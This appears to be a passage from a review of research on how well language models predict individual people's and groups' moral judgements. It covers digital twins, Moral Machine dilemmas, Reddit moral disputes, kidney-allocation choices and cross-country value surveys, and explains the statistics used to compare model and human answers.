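As in the kidney test, other methods predicted more accurately from the same information about the person. Copying the majority answer of the respondents most similar to the person scored 73.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 54.3% with 200 statements, reached 74.7% after fine-tuning on other respondents' data. Both methods had an advantage over GPT-4o because they used other people's answers to the test questions. But the worldwide majority rule, a comparison the kidney test lacks, had that advantage too, so the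 further gain of nearly ten points over it must come largely from knowing something about the individual.

Most of these questions are about topics such as trust, happiness, migration and politics. The category closest to moral judgement is ethical values and norms, where GPT-4o scored 77.8% with 200 statements and 65.5% without. Jiang and colleagues give no majority score for that category, so the 77.8% might be no better than always guessing the majority answer. The category also covers attitudes towards kinds of acts, not choices in particular cases.

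A person's country is a poor guide to their individual views. *DVMap* (2026) found that Americans disagreed widely on nearly half of the survey's questions, and that religion, income or occupation predicted answers about some kinds of values better than country did.

### Value profiles

A list of 200 statements is hard to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) replaces such lists with a value profile, a short text describing the values that seem to explain a person's answers. Anyone can read and correct the profile. One language model writes it from a sample of the person's ratings, and a second, fine-tuned on other people's data, uses it to predict the person's other ratings.

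To measure how much a description $g$ reveals about a person, they compared the average log loss on held-out ratings with and without it:

$$\text{usable information} = L(\text{no description}) - L(g)$$

On all four large data sets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information in the original examples. Demographic facts added little, except on a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

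Sorensen and colleagues then tried sharing profiles between people. On the opinion survey and a set of toxicity ratings, assigning each person one of eight profiles predicted ratings about as well as writing a separate profile for each person. For populations like these, a few profiles may capture most of the differences that a single aggregate profile misses. Eight profiles kept much less of the information on hate speech and moral judgements. The moral result is weak evidence about people, however, because each "rater" in that data set appears to stand for a written value rather than a person.

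A profile can also come straight from a questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes 19 basic values such as security, achievement and caring for others. When a user asks for advice, their system rates how relevant each value $v$ is to the question and computes

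$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

where $r_v$ is the relevance (0, 0.5 or 1) and $u_v$ is the importance of the value to the user, relative to the user's own average. It then steers the advice towards the two values with the highest scores. Suppose a question about a job offer fully involves security and achievement and partly involves caring for others. A user with scores of 0.8 for security, −0.5 for achievement and 1.2 for caring gets products of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6. The advice will stress security and caring and play down achievement.

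This selection worked better than giving the model the full profile, which suggests that irrelevant personal information can make the advice worse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aim to reflect a user's priorities, not to predict the user's choices. This is sensible for an adviser, since people often ask for advice because they haven't decided. But it means we can't tell from their results whether users would choose what the advice favours.

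### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one person, using a large amount of data about that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to build twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes towards algorithms that screen job applicants.

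Peng and colleagues define accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high if the people who gave higher answers had twins that did so too.

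| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It improved the correlation more, which can happen because accuracy depends on how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation depends on whether the twins' answers vary with the people's. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, and twins built from full data might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

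The twins showed flattening at the level of individuals. They resembled the generic model more than they resembled the people they represented, and their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Averaging the twins' answers did not reliably cancel out their errors. The twins' average missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the typical error from asking ten people. Because the twins share one underlying model, their errors can all be in the same direction. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not fix the problem, and the best correlation of any version was 0.232.

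### Reconciling 85% with 0.20

In one project, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported that the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

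That 85% is a ratio, so it depends on its denominator. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a later revision of the work using Claude Opus 5.5, gives the underlying percentages. The interview-based agents matched 69.4% of people's answers, and people repeated 79.5% of their own, for a ratio of 87%. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone matched 59.3%, for a ratio of 75%, so most of a high ratio can be achieved without any information about the individual.

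A fairer scale would start at the most common answer and end at people's own consistency:

$$\frac{69.4 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = 0.50$$

On this scale, a model given the interviews gets halfway. Adding the person's other survey answers raises accuracy to 72.8%, two-thirds of the way. With demographic facts alone, accuracy is 60.4%, about a twentieth of the way.

The mega-study's correlation of 0.20 has no such divisor, and because it is computed across people, predicting answers that everyone shares does not raise it. Peng and colleagues note that the original interview study reported a much higher correlation, but computed it across questions for each person. Suppose people rate how wrong three acts are from 1 to 7, and nearly everyone puts murder near 7, lying to a friend near 4 and jaywalking near 2. If a model predicts 7, 4 and 2 for everybody, its predictions will correlate almost perfectly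 with each person's ratings across the three acts, but they won't show which of two people is stricter about lying.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found medium to large correlations across questions within a person, but for the same twins, correlations across people on a single task were mostly below 0.30. They used the data set behind the mega-study's twins. The data set's creators had earlier reported that their own twins predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people reproduced them, so twins from one source can produce figures like both 85% and 0.20.

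Interviews raised accuracy nine points above demographics in Park and colleagues' study, whereas 500 answers raised it by only 0.2 points in the mega-study. The choice of measure does not fully explain this difference. Part of it probably comes from how closely the new questions resemble the information the model was given. The interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, and participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions. The mega-study was designed to use new tasks.

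Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) supports this explanation. They built twins of 500 Germans from a household survey with more than 900 answers per person and tested them on other questions from the same survey. The best correlation, computed across people as in the mega-study, was 0.59, and the best accuracy was 78.8%.

Newer models may also make better use of personal data. Given only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with its own generic answers 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey data, it agreed with its generic answers 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The twins' tendency to give generic answers is therefore not inevitable, at least on attitude surveys.

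### From attitudes to moral choices

Of these tests, only the kidney study asked models to predict what particular people would choose in moral dilemmas. Moral attitudes are one of 13 categories in the World Values Survey work. The General Social Survey questions concern politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The German questions include work and household circumstances, and the mega-study covers topics from luxury shopping to privacy. Accuracy in predicting answers on these subjects may not carry over to moral choices.

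Park and colleagues came closest to measuring moral conduct with five economic games played for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic facts missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and predictions from interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Guessing the sample's average missed by 0.28, while people's repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. The personal data that predicted attitudes well did not help predict who would be generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

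Zhang and Ma's twins also mispredicted answers to a vaccination scenario that tests omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in this scenario. Twins built on five models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, so most people who would refuse had a twin that accepted.

Moral questions may be especially hard for digital twins because one answer often sounds better than the other. In the mega-study, twins were worse at capturing differences between people when social desirability was salient, and they tended to give the more respectable answer. Twins are therefore most likely to misstate the views of people with unpopular moral opinions.

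## Model verdicts compared with the spread of human verdicts

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rate how moral or immoral 464 short scenarios were, such as yelling at a waiter or saving someone from being hit by a car. People had rated the same scenarios in five earlier studies. After seeing 16 other scenarios as examples, the model gave ratings that correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In one of the five data sets, the researchers could also separate people by sex and age, and the correlation was above 0.93 for every group.

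Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested why moral ratings might be easy to predict. People's ratings depend heavily on whether an act was intentional, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, and a model can usually identify these features in a text. GPT-3.5 did worse when considerations conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

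A correlation with average ratings also does not show how much people disagree. If half of people give an act the highest rating and half give it the lowest, its average is the midpoint of the scale, the same as for an act that everyone rates as neutral. A model that rates both acts at the midpoint matches both averages. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that a language model can stand in for only a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's judgements to the most common one.

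### Thirty scenarios reworded

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For example, changing one letter made a person cut off a local elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. They included Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which its developers had built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on psychology experiments.

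| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners was 2.60, and it fell to −1.35 when the prisoners were *rightfully* convicted. GPT-4o mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. It also rated shaving the elder (−3.82) almost as low as shaming him (−3.90). Centaur, which was fine-tuned on millions of human choices, did no better on this task than the general-purpose model it was built on.

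One explanation is that the models had memorised the original scenarios or people's reactions to them. Dillion and colleagues checked for this by examining how GPT-3.5 completed the opening fragments of texts, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, a review of such studies. That check can detect word-for-word recall, but a model could pass it and still rely on having read many similar sentences. Schröder and colleagues argue that models do rely on this, and that they generalise to texts with similar wording rather than similar meaning.

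The rewording results fit this argument, but the fall in the correlations exaggerates the problem, because the reworded test was harder as well as less familiar. On the original wording, people's average rating was above 2.3 for every good act and below −1.9 for every bad one. A rater that could say only "good" or "bad" would have correlated with people at 0.99, so the models' near-perfect scores show little more than that they can tell good acts from bad ones. On the new wording, 28 of the 30 averages lie between −2 and 2, so a high correlation requires much finer judgement.

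The change in ratings is better evidence of memorisation, since people's ratings changed five times as much as GPT-4o mini's, but it isn't proof. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. A model may have treated the wording as a mistake and rated the more usual version, although the instructions warned that strange wording was deliberate. A better test would use new scenarios that are as clear-cut as the old ones, and newer models, because none of these four reasons at length before answering.

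In the same data, people disagreed more about the reworded scenarios than about the original ones. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, averaged 1.6 points on the original scenarios and 2.2 on the reworded ones. GPT-4o mini still gave almost the same rating each time it judged a given reworded scenario, with the standard deviation of its ten ratings averaging 0.24.

### The Moral Machine put to language models

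Other researchers have turned Moral Machine dilemmas into text and asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". The largest early test was by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, who gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 random dilemmas each. From the answers they calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for the website's users, one for each feature such as age or species. They then combined the differences into a single distance

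$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the model's effect for feature $i$ and $h_i$ is the human one.

The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest to people, at 0.6. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models were at 0.7 to 0.8, most GPT-4o and o1 models at 0.9 to 1.0, and Claude 3 Opus at 1.2. The median was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for models with downloadable weights, but the gap disappeared when bin Ahmad and Takemoto counted only downloadable models with more than 10 billion parameters.

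A model that chose at random would have nine effects of zero, so its distance from people would depend only on the size of the human effects. These are about 0.6 for species and for number of lives, 0.5 for age and smaller for the rest, which gives a distance of roughly 1.1. The typical commercial model was only slightly closer to people than that, and many small models were further away. The 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 had distances of about 2.0 and more often chose to save the *smaller* group.

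The better models still differed from people, largely because they exaggerated preferences that people also hold. GPT-4's effects for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were both above 0.9. People spare the human in about 80% of dilemmas that set humans against pets, while GPT-4 did so in more than 95%. Its preference for pedestrians over passengers was 0.5 and its preference for women was 0.4, compared with 0.1 for people in both cases.

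According to bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the models may be taking principles such as "women and children first" from their training text and applying them too rigidly. A simpler explanation is that the human figures are averages over people who disagree. If 80% of people would spare the human and a model always does too, the effect is 0.6 for people and 1.0 for the model. Such a model would have perfect majority accuracy on those dilemmas. It is hard to tell from the Moral Machine data which explanation is right, because a session had only 13 dilemmas, too few to show how rigid any one person's preferences are.

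Some of the models' preferences ran in the opposite direction from the human ones. GPT-4 slightly favoured large people over fit ones, and Claude 3 Opus favoured low-status characters over high-status ones. The distance measure counts both as errors, but many of the website's users chose equal treatment for fitness and social status when they had sliders instead of forced choices. A model that does not favour executives over homeless people may therefore be closer to what those users wanted than the distance suggests.

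### Larger models and newer models

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Distance fell with size $S$ according to

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Under the fitted equation, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to human verdicts, so halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many. In the equation's simplest version, a typical model's distance is about 1.4 with 1 billion parameters, 0.9 with 100 billion and 0.7 with 1 trillion. At around 10 billion, the model is as far from human verdicts as a coin toss is. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and large models differed less from one another than small ones did.

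Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people. Takemoto estimates that reasoning cut the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, but by only about 9% for one with 100 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type. The earlier test had already found that an update could increase the distance, which doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1 of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model.

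The trend is less certain for the best-known systems because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so Takemoto relied on outside estimates. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study covers little time in which to detect gradual progress and doesn't directly test the models of late 2026. Takemoto also can't rule out that the dilemmas were in the training data, and larger models might have memorized more of them.

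Larger models come closer to the aggregate profile of the website's users, but they don't necessarily represent the disagreement behind it. A model could reproduce all nine effects exactly and still give the same answer every time to a given dilemma.

### 1,618 quarrels from Reddit

Comparing spreads directly requires many human answers to the same case, which the Moral Machine rarely provides. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with their direct replies, from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum. They kept only the replies that judged the poster either in the wrong or not in the wrong, which were 98.6% of the total, and treated these as verdicts of "unacceptable" and "acceptable" respectively.

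The researchers showed models neutral retellings of the posts, written by GPT-4o mini, because models tend to side with whoever is telling the story and may have learned the forum's habits from training on Reddit. They then asked GPT-4o mini three times whether each retelling still resembled the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

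The retelling reduced the models' bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, models matched people well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator and much less well when over 90% opposed them. On the retellings, models matched people about equally well in both cases.

Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a verdict and a reason each time. Russo and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. They ran every model at two temperature settings, which control how random its word choices are.

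| System | Mean gap, temperature 0 | Mean gap, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of several models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The council draws its answers from different models and treats each model as a separate judge. On the most contested dilemmas, where people were close to evenly split, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and to 0.34 for the GPT models. When people are evenly split, a gap of 0.34 means that a model gave one of the two answers in about 84% of runs. The preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) adds that this answer was usually "acceptable".

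### How small the gap could be

Even a model with exactly the right proportions would not score zero, because both shares come from a limited number of answers. If $n$ people and $n$ runs of the model each choose "acceptable" with probability $p$, chance alone produces an average gap of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is 0.10 when there are 32 answers on each side and an even split. The table compares such a faithful sampler with two crude strategies. It treats the middle of each consensus band as typical of that band.

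| Consensus level | Always gives the majority answer | Gives each answer in exactly half of runs | Faithful sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The data set has almost the same number of dilemmas in each band, so the unweighted means apply. The best systems, at 0.22 to 0.25, barely beat the crude strategies, one of which requires no moral knowledge. A realistic target is around 0.08 rather than zero, so the best systems fall short by about 0.15.

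Russo and colleagues stress that models match people when people agree and fail when they don't. The table shows that any model leaning strongly towards the majority answer will produce this pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of how a model handles hard cases. The GPT models had a smaller gap on the most contested dilemmas (0.34) than always giving the majority answer would (0.45). Their overall gap was no smaller than that strategy's, so they must have done worse on some of the dilemmas where people lean clearly one way, either by picking the unpopular side or by varying their answers too much.

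### Reasons as well as verdicts

The dataset also includes the reasons that people and models gave. Russo and colleagues used another language model to extract 3,783 different expressions of values from these reasons, then grouped them into 60 values such as autonomy, honesty and loyalty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were in both top tens, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

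This is good evidence that the models' explanations were more uniform than people's, but weaker evidence that their moral thinking was narrower, because 32 strangers writing in their own words will bring up more varied considerations than one model writing 32 times. The difference was also smaller within individual dilemmas. On a measure of variety from 0 (one value only) to 1 (all values equally common), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Russo and colleagues then developed Dynamic Moral Profiling, a prompting method that draws on the values people mention.

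### Which people and which cases

Forum users are not a representative sample of any country's population. If early comments influence later ones, the recorded split may also differ from the split 32 people would produce independently. A model with a gap of zero would match this forum's commenters, who may not resemble the people asking a chatbot for advice.

The filtering discarded about 93% of the retellings, which may have left an unusual set of dilemmas. GPT-4o mini did the rewriting and the filtering, and was also one of the models tested.

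The people and the models also judged different texts. People replied to the original posts, while the models read retellings and judged "the main actor". In one published example, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report on her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, and either sister could be the main actor. Russo and colleagues checked the retellings with 100 participants. When asked about basic facts such as who the narrator was, readers of the retellings gave the most common answer among readers of the originals 86–92% of the time. This suggests that the retellings kept the plots, but they could still have left out morally important details, which may account for some of the gap between human and model verdicts.

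An earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), used the original posts and allowed all five of the forum's verdicts, including that everyone or no one was to blame. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, judged 10,826 posts two or three times each. Each model was fairly consistent across repeats, but the models often disagreed with one another. In one post, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her anxious 18-year-old sister. Two models blamed the woman, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both.

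Taken together, the seven models came close to the forum's consensus. Combining models that each have fixed but different views produces disagreement, which may be why the council had the smallest gap in the later study. But the council's gap of 0.22 was only one point smaller than that of o1 alone, and models from different companies may not divide over the same cases as people do.

### Who should get the kidney

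Forum commenters choose which posts to answer, whereas participants in an experiment all judge the same cases. In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues tested predictions of individual people and also compared models with a whole group of participants on 14 fixed pairs of patients. The patients again differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. Each model judged each pair 60 times.

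On average, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice for that pair. Dickerson and colleagues compared each model's answers with that model's own most common choice. The share that differed ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with GPT-4o at 3.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.6%. These percentages measure how much answers vary within each group or model, not how often a model disagrees with people.

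A language model asked 60 times behaves much like one person with firm opinions. In Boerstler and colleagues' repeated kidney sessions, individuals also kept to their usual answer most of the time, even on contested pairs. Comparing one model with a crowd may therefore seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison reflects how people use these systems. Many users consult the same model, so its most common answer reaches all of them, whereas people who consult different doctors or friends hear different views.

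A model's verdicts can vary little over repeated runs because the question is asked in exactly the same way each time, so consistency doesn't mean that the model has a settled view. When the researchers swapped the order of the two patient descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a different patient in 36% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 7%. Nearly all the changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

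### What the models put first

Models agreed with most people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should have priority when nothing else differed. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. Models and people differed more when considerations conflicted. In a second comparison, 289 people and nine models chose between every pair of eight patients, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or recovering from skin cancer. People tended to put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. DeepSeek's two models always favoured the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker.

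Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people weigh considerations flexibly while models apply rigid priorities. This is true of the pooled answers, but pooling can make people look more flexible than they are. If 60% of people always favoured the younger patient and 40% always favoured the lighter drinker, the group's choices would look like a compromise between age and drinking, even though each person applied one fixed rule. The rigid models may therefore resemble some individuals quite well.

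A third comparison used pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' work. When one patient was better on every count, over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. On several contested pairs, most models chose the patient that most people had rejected. Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and how much the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. These differences in priorities are real, but on the most evenly split pairs the models still agreed with almost half of people.

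### Offering a coin toss

Dickerson and colleagues added a third option, "Flip a coin", to test whether models gave one-sided answers only because the question allowed nothing else. People used it in most scenarios, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less often than people. Replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed the results for a few models, but indecision remained rare.

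Adding randomness didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 2, twice the normal setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but they also often produced gibberish, so the choice seems to reflect malfunction rather than doubt.

Dickerson and colleagues treat choosing the coin flip as a sign of indecision. But some people may choose it with full confidence because they think two patients with equal claims should have equal chances. Either way, a model that never chooses the coin flip fails to represent the people who do.

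### Training on a few thousand decisions

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to correct the models by fine-tuning. They took 30 decisions from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and trained four models with downloadable weights to predict them. They then tested the models on ten further decisions from each person. For comparison, they fitted a small neural network and a decision tree to the same data.

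| Predictor | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin toss, before | With coin toss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

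Accuracy rose by 15 to 19 percentage points with two options and by 13 to 21 points with the coin toss. The models also began choosing the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependents about as often as people did. But the best models only matched the simple learners, so their general knowledge of language and morality seems to have added little on this narrow task.

The comparison also suggests that accounting for individual preferences adds only a few percentage points of accuracy beyond the pattern people share. The simple learners here appear to have used everyone's decisions together, with no information about who made each one, and reached about 77%. In the per-person test, a small network fitted separately to each participant reached 82.4%. The two tests used different decisions, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

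After fine-tuning, models that had never chosen the coin toss began to do so, but often in different cases from people. More than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin toss. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't fully calibrate the models' indecision to people's.

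These two percentages can't establish that on their own. Suppose people choose the coin 20% of the time and nothing about the patients predicts when. A model that also chose it at random 20% of the time would match the human rate for every case. Yet the person would have picked a patient in 80% of the cases where the model chose the coin, and the model would miss 80% of the cases where the person chose it. The results show that the models can't predict when a particular person will be undecided. To find out whether they are calibrated to the group, researchers would have to give many people the same pairs and compare how often people and models choose the coin for each pair.

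## Survey comparisons across countries and social groups

The Reddit commenters and the kidney-study participants were each a single pool of people, so comparing a model with them can't show whether it represents differences between countries. International surveys allow that comparison because people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. Many researchers who use these surveys compare averages, which a model can get wrong in several ways.

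Suppose people in three countries rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and three models estimate each country's average rating.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 3 | 5 | 7 | – |
| Model 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Every average is too high |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | The countries are too similar |
| Model 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | The wrong country is the permissive one |

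Model 1 has the differences between countries exactly right, and Model 2 has the overall level exactly right. The average squared error over the countries is the sum of three terms:

$$(\bar m-\bar h)^2 + (s_m-s_h)^2 + 2 s_m s_h(1-r)$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the model's and the survey's averages over all countries, $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of their country averages, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of country averages. The first term measures error in the overall average, the second measures error in how much countries differ, and the third measures error in which countries score higher.

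This formula does not include variation within a country. As with the average ratings that Dillion and colleagues used, an average of 5 in Country B could mean that everyone answered 5 or that half answered 2 and half answered 8. Subtracting two points corrects Model 1, and doubling each country's distance from 5 corrects Model 2, but no adjustment to an average can recover the distribution of answers.

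### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested how well models estimate country averages. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), 90,802 people in 48 countries had filled in the revised Moral Foundations questionnaire, which gives scores for six moral values. The researchers reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate each statement from 1 to 5. They asked each question ten times, which produced 103,680 answers. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

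The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. They also underestimated equality in most countries and overestimated authority in Western ones. They underestimated equality and purity most in less Westernised regions. Across all six values combined, the models overestimated the moral concern that people reported in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The total error was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

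The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations when prompted in local languages. The researchers tested this by surveying another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioning the models in the same languages, which included Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. A second questionnaire, based on a theory that morality consists of ways of cooperating, such as helping family and returning favours, showed the same pattern in 63 countries.

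Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping. People often overrate the good qualities of groups like their own and underrate those of outsiders, and models trained mostly on Western text may do something similar. Compression, the error of making countries too similar, could produce part of the same pattern. If Nigerians averaged 4.2 on some value and Canadians 3.2, a model that moved both towards 3.7 would underestimate Nigerians and overestimate Canadians without favouring either. A Western country with an unusually high score would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model biased towards the West would overestimate it, while one that only compresses would underestimate it. However, compression can't explain why care came out too high and purity too low overall, because moving countries closer together doesn't change their average.

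Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same questionnaire to six models with downloadable weights, 50 times for each of 19 countries, and concluded that models homogenise moral differences. The results support this for some of the models. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 statements, and Llama 3.1 8B's on 21. But the answers of Mistral 123B and both Qwen 2.5 models differed on at least 32. Naming a country changed these three models' answers, though not necessarily towards the views of people in that country.

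Larger models were not reliably better. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 came closer to people's answers than the 72-billion-parameter version. However, the reported error sizes are hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B's reported average difference from Japanese respondents is 4.3, but two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The models in both of these studies are now several generations old. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested newer models, but on everyday norms instead of moral values. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations. The models estimated each society's average rating on a scale from −2.5 to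 2.5.

| Model | Size of differences between societies (real size = 1) | Correlation with the real differences | Average error | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

All four models rated the behaviours as less acceptable than people did. They also understated the differences between societies by more than half, and often misjudged which societies were more permissive.

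The formula for squared error shows how the last two problems are connected. For a given correlation $r$, the error is smallest when $s_m = r\,s_h$, so a model with little information about which societies differ minimizes its error by keeping its estimates close together. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so its error would be smallest if the differences between its estimates were 27% as large as the real differences. They were 49% as large, so stretching them to full size would make the estimates less accurate. The more basic problem is that the model has too little information about particular societies, or that the prompt fails to bring out the information it has.

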